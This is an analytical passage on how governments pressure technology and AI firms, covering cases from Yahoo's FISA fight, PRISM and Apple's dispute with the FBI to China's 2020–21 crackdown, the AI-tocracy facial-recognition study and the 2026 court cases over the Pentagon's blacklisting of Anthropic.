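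Congress passed a temporary law in August 2007 that let the government order companies to help it monitor people it reasonably believed were abroad. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders violated its customers' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, ordered Yahoo to comply on 25 April 2008 (ODNI, 2014). It held that the surveillance did not require a warrant because its purpose was foreign intelligence, and that the government's safeguards were adequate.

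Two weeks later the government asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt. It wanted a fine of $250,000 a day that would double every week, as DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014) reports. After n weeks the total would be

$1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1).

Yahoo reported on its compliance within five days of the request for fines. It lost its appeal on 22 August, 15 weeks after that request. If the fines had started at once and Yahoo had held out until then, it would have owed about $57 billion, more than the $44.6 billion Microsoft had offered for the whole company that February.

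The state could therefore have bankrupted Yahoo. Nash's bargaining formula leaves out threats of this kind. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, defended the pressure by telling the court that terrorists used Yahoo and that only the company had access to some of their messages. With the court's permission, officials also showed documents from the case to companies that had never gone to court, to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over*.

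In July 2008 Congress replaced the temporary law with the FISA Amendments Act. The Act required courts to dismiss customers' lawsuits against telephone companies that had handed over their calls after 2001 if the attorney general certified that the government had told the companies in writing that the programme was lawful. It also added safeguards for Americans. A court now had to approve the rules for handling their data, and the government could target an American abroad only if a court found that he was working for a foreign power. Foreigners received much less protection.

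In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about PRISM, the programme that grew out of these laws. The documents listed nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Journalists first reported that the NSA took data directly from the companies' servers, which the companies denied. An official oversight board later described a narrower process in which the government gave a company specific identifiers, such as email addresses, and the company had to hand over the matching communications. In a separate programme, the NSA copied traffic in bulk from the internet's main lines with help from AT&T and others. It also tapped the links between Google's data centres without the company's knowledge.

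### Surveillance and denial through hubs

Farrell and Newman's theory explains why one government could see so much. Every new user gains most by joining the network that others already use, so a few well-connected points, or hubs, come to handle most of the traffic. About 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of internet traffic between continents, and many of the largest online companies are American. Businesses built these hubs to save money or to win markets, but they also gave governments two kinds of power:

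- **The panopticon effect** is the ability to gather information from what passes through a hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.
- **The chokepoint effect** is the ability to deny others access to a hub that they cannot easily avoid.

In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Farrell and Newman add that, besides a central position, a government needs jurisdiction over the network's hub and laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner obey.

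They compare the internet with SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. The United States and its allies used SWIFT both to monitor payments and to shut banks out of the system, which by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions. SWIFT refused to share its records with an anti-money-laundering body in 1992, but after the attacks of September 2001 the U.S. Treasury issued subpoenas for them. These were hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, and ending this ban became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear negotiations.

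Farrell and Newman argue that the United States used the internet for surveillance but largely avoided using it to exclude anyone. In their account, it held back because it lacked institutions that could make online companies cut others off, and because it believed that it gained from openness. Another possible reason is that the threat of exclusion would have driven foreigners away from American services and destroyed those services' value as a hub.

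Events in 2018 and 2019 fit the theory only partly. Farrell and Newman expected the United States to need European agreement to use SWIFT against Iran. But in 2018 it abandoned the nuclear deal and threatened new sanctions, and SWIFT cut off important Iranian institutions despite the European Union's objections. In May 2019 the Commerce Department restricted sales to the Chinese telephone maker Huawei, and Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei models. The government evidently had a law that could make an online company deny its services to a foreign firm, which suggests that its earlier restraint was due more to choice than to missing institutions.

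The encryption dispute supports the theory better. In the 1990s the government had the laws and agencies to block exports, but it had no hub to control, because anyone could copy the encryption methods. Farrell and Newman also expected countries that feared exclusion to build alternatives. China already had its own online companies, which it had protected from American competitors, and American restrictions on the telecommunications firm ZTE in 2018 made China keener to produce its own chips.

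### Encryption by default, and Apple's dispute with the FBI

The theory accounts less for what the owner of a hub might do. After 2013 American companies had a commercial reason to give the US government less data, because foreign customers and governments now saw them as partners of the NSA. Google encrypted the links between its data centres. In September 2014 Apple changed its iPhone software so that it could no longer unlock a customer's phone for the police. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, finished encrypting its users' messages from end to end in 2016. It could no longer give governments messages they could read, though they could still ask it who had contacted whom, and when.

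In June 2015, Congress passed a law that ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. PRISM continued, and in January 2018 Congress renewed its legal basis for another six years. Snowden's disclosures therefore led Congress to restrict surveillance of Americans much more than surveillance of foreigners.

Apple's new policy led to an open conflict with the FBI in 2016. In December 2015 a married couple had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI had recovered the husband's iPhone. Apple had already given investigators his online backups, which it could decrypt, but the latest was several weeks old. A computer could try all 10,000 possible four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes, at 80 milliseconds each, but the phone imposed delays after wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten.

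On 16 February a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections. She relied on a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, replied in a public letter that such software could unlock other phones, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook supported Apple in court. The FBI answered that it wanted access to only one phone, and that the phone's owner, the killer's employer, had agreed.

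The government withdrew in March, after somebody outside Apple had unlocked the phone for the FBI, which no longer needed the company's help. The courts therefore never settled whether the government could make a company write such software. An official inquiry later found that the FBI had not fully explored its own technical options before going to court. Some officials may have wanted a legal precedent more than access to this particular phone.

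### Google's employees and Project Maven

The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to analyze drone footage with AI. Google supplied software that could identify objects such as vehicles and people in the video. When employees learned of the contract, more than 4,000 of them signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but did not rule out all military work.

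The signatories made up less than 5% of the parent company's 85,000 employees. They had influence because AI specialists were scarce and could easily find jobs elsewhere, and because the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. Even the $250 million a year that some managers hoped for would have been a tiny part of the company's revenue.

The state lost relatively little when Google left, because other contractors continued the project. Microsoft and Amazon also said that year that they would keep working with the military. Employees could change what their own company supplied, but the Defense Department could still turn to other suppliers.

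### Testing the power of loyal customers

*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2019) offers a different explanation of why governments had left these companies alone. Political scientists usually attribute business influence to lobbying and donations, or to politicians' fear that firms will stop investing. Culpepper and Thelen argue that large platforms, meaning companies through which people reach goods, services or information, have a further source of power. Their customers rely on them every day and like them, so politicians hesitate to interfere. People also depend on electricity companies, but they are happy for the state to restrain them.

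Opinion polls provide some support for this. In 2018 about three-quarters of people in an international survey trusted technology companies to do what is right. In an American survey the same year, 56 per cent thought technology companies should restrict false information online even if it meant some loss of freedom, while 39 per cent wanted the government to do so. These answers may reflect distrust of government as much as loyalty to platforms.

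Culpepper and Thelen expect the alliance between a company and its customers to break down when an issue sets their interests against each other, or when it makes people think as citizens rather than consumers. Uber won over many American cities by presenting itself as the customer's friend against taxi monopolies. A Danish trade union argued in videos that Uber's drivers avoided the taxes that paid for the welfare state. The videos had more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber met much stronger opposition there.

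The clearest American example came in January 2012, when Congress was considering two bills against online piracy that would have made internet companies block foreign websites. Wikipedia closed its English site for a day in protest, and Google collected millions of signatures on a petition. Congress shelved both bills within days.

The disputes over security fit the theory less well. Software firms beat the government on encryption by 2000, before any online platform had a mass following comparable to Facebook's, so they did not need consumer loyalty to win. Yahoo had hundreds of millions of users in 2008, but it could not appeal to them because the case was secret. Yahoo's case is consistent with the theory if platforms need publicity to exercise their power, and it gives a government a reason to keep its demands on platforms secret.

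Snowden's disclosures are better evidence, because customers suddenly learned that companies they trusted had been passing on their data. Culpepper and Thelen, drawing on research by Agustín Rossi, argue that the resulting anger helped to strengthen the General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law that the European Parliament was already drafting. Newspaper coverage of privacy in five large countries rose sharply when the story broke. The timing supports their argument, though Parliament might have passed a strict law anyway.

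In the United States, the companies responded to the same disclosures by siding with their customers against the government. Apple did this most openly, but without majority support from the public. In a Pew poll in February 2016, 51 per cent of Americans said Apple should unlock the San Bernardino phone and 38 per cent said it should not. Apple was able to keep refusing at least partly because the FBI found another way into the phone. Google's employees determined the outcome of the Maven dispute, and its customers hardly took part.

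Culpepper and Thelen doubt that angry consumers can restrain platforms for long, and expect courts and competition authorities to do more because they are better insulated from public opinion. The secret surveillance court was also insulated from public opinion, but it made Yahoo serve the state and did not protect Yahoo's users from the company or the government.

By 2018 the companies' legal protection at home was also less secure. That spring Congress made its first major exception to Section 230, removing protection from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Large internet companies opposed the bill at first, but Facebook and the industry's main association later supported a revised version, which the Senate passed by 97 votes to 2.

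## Internet and AI firms under the Chinese party-state

Chinese internet platforms, which never had protection like that of Section 230, had to remove whatever the authorities prohibited and risked losing their licences if they missed too much. In 2018 regulators shut down a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ByteDance's founder apologised publicly and promised to increase the number of people checking content from 6,000 to 10,000.

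The companies put up with this partly because the government kept out their strongest competitors. Its filtering system, the Great Firewall, has blocked Facebook and Twitter since 2009, and Google gave up its mainland search engine in 2010 after a dispute over hacking and censorship. In *Agility Over Stability*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2022) writes that the Firewall helped Chinese companies grow exponentially. They included Alibaba, which began as an online marketplace, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat.

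### Foreign money through a side door

The young companies needed foreign capital, but Chinese law restricted foreign ownership of internet businesses. They got around this with a structure called a variable interest entity:

1. The founders registered a holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, and sold its shares to foreign investors.
2. The holding company set up a subsidiary in China.
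3. The founders personally owned a separate Chinese company, which held the licences.
4. Contracts gave the subsidiary control of the licensed company and a right to its profits.

People who bought Alibaba shares in New York therefore owned a claim on contracts that a Chinese court might refuse to enforce. For years the government neither clearly approved the structure nor banned it. In 2011 Yahoo, a large shareholder in Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had moved the payment service Alipay to a company he controlled. Ma said central-bank rules on foreign ownership had forced the move.

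In return for shelter and tolerance, the companies censored their users, gave police data on request, and supplied jobs and growth. But in 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to share customers' loan data with a credit bureau that the central bank supported. Zhang adds that the companies lobbied top leaders directly, and that regulators hesitated to punish an industry the leaders favoured. Censorship muted merchants' and delivery workers' complaints about the platforms.

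### The reversal of 2020–21

Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, ran Alipay and arranged loans for its users. It was due to list its shares in November 2020, in a sale that Euromoney's *Financial regulation* describes as the biggest in history, at $35 billion. On 24 October, Ma gave a speech in Shanghai comparing China's state banks to pawnshops and saying that regulators did not understand technology. The authorities halted the listing 48 hours before trading was due to start. Andrew Collier, who has written a book on the crackdown, cites a Wall Street Journal report that China's leader, Xi Jinping, personally approved the decision.

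The regulators did have reason to worry about Ant. By mid-2020 it had about 2.15 trillion yuan of loans outstanding, but banks and other investors had put up about 98 per cent of the money and would bear most of the losses. The day before the halt, regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan made jointly with a bank. Applying that minimum to all of Ant's lending would have raised its own exposure from about 43 billion yuan to 645 billion.

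Other agencies soon acted too. In April 2021 the antitrust authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 per cent of its 2019 domestic sales, for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. That October it fined the food-delivery company Meituan for similar conduct. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, and two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began investigating it. Collier writes that Didi had to take down more than 25 apps. New laws that year restricted what companies could do with data, and a later rule required any platform with data on more than a million users to pass a security review before listing abroad.

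The state also bought small shareholdings with special rights, often called golden shares. In April 2021 state investors, including a fund linked to the CAC, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The state took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo, a social media company, and later Alibaba. A 1 per cent shareholder normally has almost no influence, so the special rights gave the state a say in these companies for very little money.

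### Risk, monopoly or control?

China's leaders gave only general explanations about consumers and financial stability, as TechCentral noted at the time. Financial risk explains the action against Ant well, but has little to do with Didi or Meituan. Regulators later turned Ant into a financial holding company under the central bank, according to The Standard's *China's big tech 'rectification' continues*. Monopoly explains the fines on Alibaba and Meituan, and American and European regulators were also pursuing their own technology giants at the time. In an early commentary, *China is leaning into antitrust regulation to stay competitive with the U.S*, Zhang (2021) accepted that Ma's speech may have been the tipping point but also pointed to longer-standing causes.

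Neither explanation accounts for the golden shares, which give officials a say over content but do nothing for borrowers or small merchants. The shares suggest that political control was at least one aim. So does the timing, because Ant's lending and Alibaba's demands on merchants had been going on for years by 2020.

Zhang's own theory is about how Chinese regulation works, whatever the leaders want. Top leaders lack specialised knowledge and depend on regulators for information. Regulators avoid confronting an industry that the leaders are promoting, so problems build up until they threaten social stability. The leaders then intervene, and every agency hurries to show that it is acting. The theory explains why such different agencies moved against such different companies within months. It explains less about why the leaders chose that autumn, and it would fit almost any crackdown that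 followed a period of lax regulation.

In Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…*, Zhang concluded that the crackdown had not brought in new competitors and seemed to have entrenched the incumbents. These results do not support the view that the crackdown was meant to curb monopolies, though a sincere attempt to do so could also have failed.

### Why the companies gave in

Alibaba accepted its fine and thanked the regulators. In the bargaining formula, its outside option was close to nothing. Its customers, staff and licences were in China, and its foreign shareholders depended on contracts the state could declare void. Zhang stresses that Chinese agencies face no strong judicial oversight, so a company could not expect a court to stop them. Alibaba also could not take its case to the public, as Apple did against the FBI.

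The state still left the founders most of their wealth and their companies, whereas the Russian government had made Gusinsky sell NTV. It had a reason to stop there, because companies that could not leave could still hire and invest less. The campaign had cost them more than $1 trillion in market value by Project Syndicate's count, and by 2022 China's economy was weak and many young people could not find work.

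The government then relaxed its campaign. In early 2023 a senior bank regulator called part of the clean-up "basically complete" and Didi began accepting new users again, as DigiChina (2023) noted. Ma gave up control of Ant, where his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 per cent. On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing and told them that their difficulties were temporary. Ma attended but did not speak. Also present was Liang Wenfeng, whose company, DeepSeek, had released a model four weeks earlier that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. A law to promote private business followed in the spring and promised equal treatment, but companies still had no independent court in which to enforce that promise against the party.

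### AI-tocracy: unrest, police and software

Some Chinese AI companies were closer to the state because the police were among their main customers. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial-recognition companies and the regime strengthen each other. They gathered 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They also matched almost 3 million government contracts to 7,837 facial-recognition companies and collected records of the companies' new software and exports.

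Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these contracts with 1,095 companies, an average of about 26 per company, which means that many of the relationships were lasting. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

**From unrest to purchases.** Beraja and colleagues compared prefectures, administrative areas usually centred on a city. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. That is about 0.7 extra contracts for every 18 extra events, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests the police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

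Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both unrest and purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather on a given day, to predict unrest. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way also led to purchases, with an estimated effect of 0.38. But the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 different splits was 0.24.

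**From purchases to less unrest.** Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so one cannot simply compare places that have it with places that don't. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that favours unrest had a weaker effect where police already owned more facial recognition. In simplified form,

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × AI stock + other terms,

with each variable in standard deviations. In a prefecture with an average stock, favourable weather raises unrest by 0.92. With one standard deviation more AI it raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had also bought many cameras, the reduction was more than half, but cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition that hospitals, schools and banks had bought had no significant effect either, which makes it less likely that well-run or technologically advanced cities simply had fewer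 protests.

The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to a half. Police who bought more AI may also have recruited more informers or settled more grievances. Using variation in the weather does not rule that out, because the weather did not determine which police bought AI.

Beraja and colleagues then followed companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. The table shows how many extra software products these companies had released two years later.

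| Comparison | All software | For government | For commercial customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With companies that had no contract | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| With companies whose first contract in such a place came from another kind of agency | 9.8 | 2.2* | 5.5 |
| The same, allowing for company size and contract value | 4.0* | −0.1* | 2.0* |

\* Not significant at the 5 per cent level.

The commercial products matter most because they suggest that companies could reuse what they had learned from police work. Access to police data is a likely reason, since an algorithm trained on millions of faces can also recognise shoppers. The third row gives reason for caution. Beraja and colleagues reply that controlling for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure, because money is one way a contract helps a company. When they used unrest predicted from the weather, the gap in total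 software stayed significant even with these controls.

Companies whose police contracts followed unrest released at least as much commercial software as those whose contracts followed calmer quarters, and perhaps slightly more. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from working for the police, and unrest adds to it by making the police buy more. Companies with these contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than those that had worked for other agencies, but very few companies exported.

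### How much reinforcement is there?

The study supports the claims that AI aids political control and that police demand leads to new software. Beraja and colleagues did not test whether the new software helped police prevent more protests than the old. They also say they do not attribute China's stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. They counted new products, which were mostly modest improvements, and could not tell whether facial recognition drew talent away from other fields. The risk that the state will seize a successful company could still outweigh the gains.

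Supplying the police also exposed firms to foreign sanctions. In 2019 the United States put SenseTime, Megvii and other leading suppliers on an export blacklist over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, who had perhaps suffered most from the technology.

Later research mostly supports the link to protest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras and compared them with 136,330 protests. It reports fewer protests in cities whose police had facial recognition, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras by themselves discouraged protest only within about 200 metres and may have moved some of it slightly further away. The results agree with the earlier finding on cameras, but they are correlations.

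The technology may also work by making officials do their jobs. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang on grid workers, who watch over households in a neighbourhood. Many now carry phones that track them and must upload photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that monitored their grid workers this way had fewer protests. If cities adopted this monitoring together with citizen surveillance, some of the apparent effect of surveilling citizens could come from monitoring the workers.

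Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, report findings less encouraging for the regime. They used two pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with national surveys, and found that people complied more at first but then got used to being watched. Adding more surveillance did not restore the initial effect. This does not contradict Beraja and colleagues, who studied protest rather than everyday compliance, but Beraja and colleagues' data may cover too short a period to show such a decline.

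*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, raises a different objection, that people who are afraid hide what they think, so an algorithm that learns from their behaviour learns from misleading signals. This is a serious problem for predicting discontent but matters less for identifying a face in a crowd, which is what the police in *AI-tocracy* were buying AI to do. None of these later works tests the other half of the argument, that repression makes suppliers more innovative.

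Language models are a harder case than facial recognition, because a model that can generate text on any subject may produce something the party forbids. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) had already weighed the data gained from surveillance against the harm censorship does to research.

### The AI developers in late 2026

Since August 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots with the CAC and keep their answers in line with "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are to write at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Zhang nevertheless considers the early approach to AI fairly lax. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she describes it as part of a repeated cycle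 of easing and tightening.

The state has been stricter about what leaves the country. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, China's Commerce Ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal broke its rules. DeepSeek has avoided most questions about foreign investors because its founder's hedge fund funded it. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax raised money in January 2026 by listing in Hong Kong, not New York.

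Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can run and adapt it. This wins users abroad but also gives the technology away. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's top models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover models that were trained on sensitive data and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are both that large.

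The draft controls would still let foreigners use the models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the Commerce Ministry promised automatic licences for open-source projects once they register (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state-linked account that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week. But a company that needs a licence, even an automatic one, depends on officials continuing to grant it. The government added algorithms to the same export-control list in 2020, after the Trump administration tried to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

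Chips have also made the developers more dependent on the state. Many rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres until an American rule began restricting this on 19 November 2026. Moonshot is especially exposed. Its next flagship model could slip to mid-2027, and a person familiar with the company told Reuters that computing capacity in China could not make up the shortfall (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Alibaba also relies heavily on data centres abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips. Despite this work, Zhipu's next flagship model is late.

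A Shanghai investor wrote that China's AI models faced their "darkest hour" in a post that circulated widely before it disappeared from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Developers that lose access to foreign computing have worse alternatives, so they have more reason to accept Beijing's terms in return for domestic chips. But the state also needs the developers, because Huawei can improve its chips for training only if capable developers use them. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

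## Frontier AI firms and governments, 2023–2026

Frontier AI firms train the most capable general models. American ones can refuse a government's terms more easily than their Chinese rivals because they have independent courts and wealthy private investors to turn to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sued the US government in March 2026 after the Defense Department blacklisted it, whereas Alibaba thanked the Chinese regulators who fined it in 2021. But American firms also want things that only a government can supply, such as export licences, faster permits for data centres and protection from stricter state laws.

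### From voluntary promises to acceleration

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration to test models for dangers before release, let outsiders take part in the testing, guard the models against theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated material. Eight more companies joined that September. An executive order in October legally required developers to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests.

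Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The next day he hosted the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Private investors were to provide the money, and Trump offered to use emergency powers to help with the electricity supply. Elon Musk, who was advising Trump and owned the rival developer xAI, said the partners did not have the money.

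OpenAI soon proposed a bargain to the government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes its submission, which suggested a "voluntary partnership" on national security and warned that state AI laws could hold the country back. Google asked for federal pre-emption, a national law that would override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal agencies to assess powerful models and share classified information about threats.

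The administration and its allies in Congress tried to give the companies what they wanted, though the companies' request does not prove that there was a deal. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

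In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some of the companies had already relaxed their rules on military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, which it had made after its employees protested over Project Maven.

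### Chip sales for a share of the revenue

The US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Trump relented that summer, on condition that Nvidia and its competitor AMD gave the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

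The arrangement had a legal problem, because the U.S. Constitution forbids taxes on exports. To get around this, the administration decided in January 2026 to charge a 25 per cent import tariff instead. The chips, which are made in Taiwan, would enter the United States for testing before going to China.

The payments are hard to justify on security grounds, because giving the government a quarter of the revenue does not make a dangerous sale safe. The administration's better argument was that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would have less reason to help Huawei improve its own chips. China's government seems to have agreed, since it discouraged companies from buying the H20. The first arrangement raised very little money.

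In August 2025 the government also became a major shareholder in Intel, the largest American chipmaker with its own advanced factories. Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive two weeks earlier. Intel received $8.9 billion, mostly from grants that the Biden administration had already awarded but not paid. In return, the government got about 10 per cent of the company at $20.47 a share. At the market price of $24.80, the shares were worth about $10.7 billion. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with it on most matters.

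Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, helps explain why officials went further with chips than with models. He measured competition in each layer of the AI industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

| Layer | Index | Roughly equivalent to |
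|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 1,150 | 9 equal suppliers |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7 equal suppliers |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2 or 3 equal suppliers |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1 dominant supplier |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 supplier |

A government that falls out with one model developer can therefore turn to several others, but it has few alternatives if it loses access to advanced chips. However, the index measures how much people use each model, not how good the model is. If one developer is well ahead in an area such as cybersecurity, a government that needs the best model for that work may have hardly any choice.

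### Anthropic refuses two uses

Anthropic was the first frontier AI firm to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (National Law Review, 2026). *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) summarises the company's later court petition, which states that the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. In September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's new AI platform, officials insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses".

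Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except two: it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough to control such weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026) reports that he accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

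The department did not want a supplier to restrict lawful military activity. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, later described the restrictions as much wider than Anthropic did. He said on television that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which would make Claude useless to most defence contractors (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He may have meant Anthropic's standard terms, since the petition describes a final offer with much narrower restrictions.

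The dispute became public in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. That law mainly lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, so it was not obvious that the law could force a company to change a product. Days later, on 27 February, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label previously associated with foreign adversaries. The Defense Department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it for military work.

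The department had an alternative supplier. Within hours of Trump's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for classified networks. The agreement allowed all lawful purposes and cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons instead of adding a separate ban.

By refusing the department's terms, Anthropic would normally have lost no more than its contract. The designation made refusal much more expensive, because thousands of companies do some work for the military. National Law Review expects some of them to stop using Claude altogether, since it can be hard to tell which office software counts as part of a defence contract. Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business.

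### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. The one in San Francisco also named seventeen other departments and agencies, from the Treasury to NASA, because Trump's order applied to the whole government (*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026)). The statutes define a supply chain risk in slightly different words, which turned out to matter.

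| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a product | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals, Washington |
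| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on three grounds: the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no notice or hearing, and had gone beyond what the statute allowed. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the government's main evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo assumed that Anthropic could still reach its models after installing them on military systems, a claim the government later abandoned. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had tried to compel Anthropic to supply the military, which he would have been unlikely to do if he thought the company was a saboteur. But she accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers,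 and she rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument.

The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating how the product works. He read the statute as depending on what a supplier does, not why. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). National Law Review reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim, because the department had not punished Anthropic during its years of public advocacy on AI safety and had kept pursuing business with the company even after it published articles calling for limits on AI.

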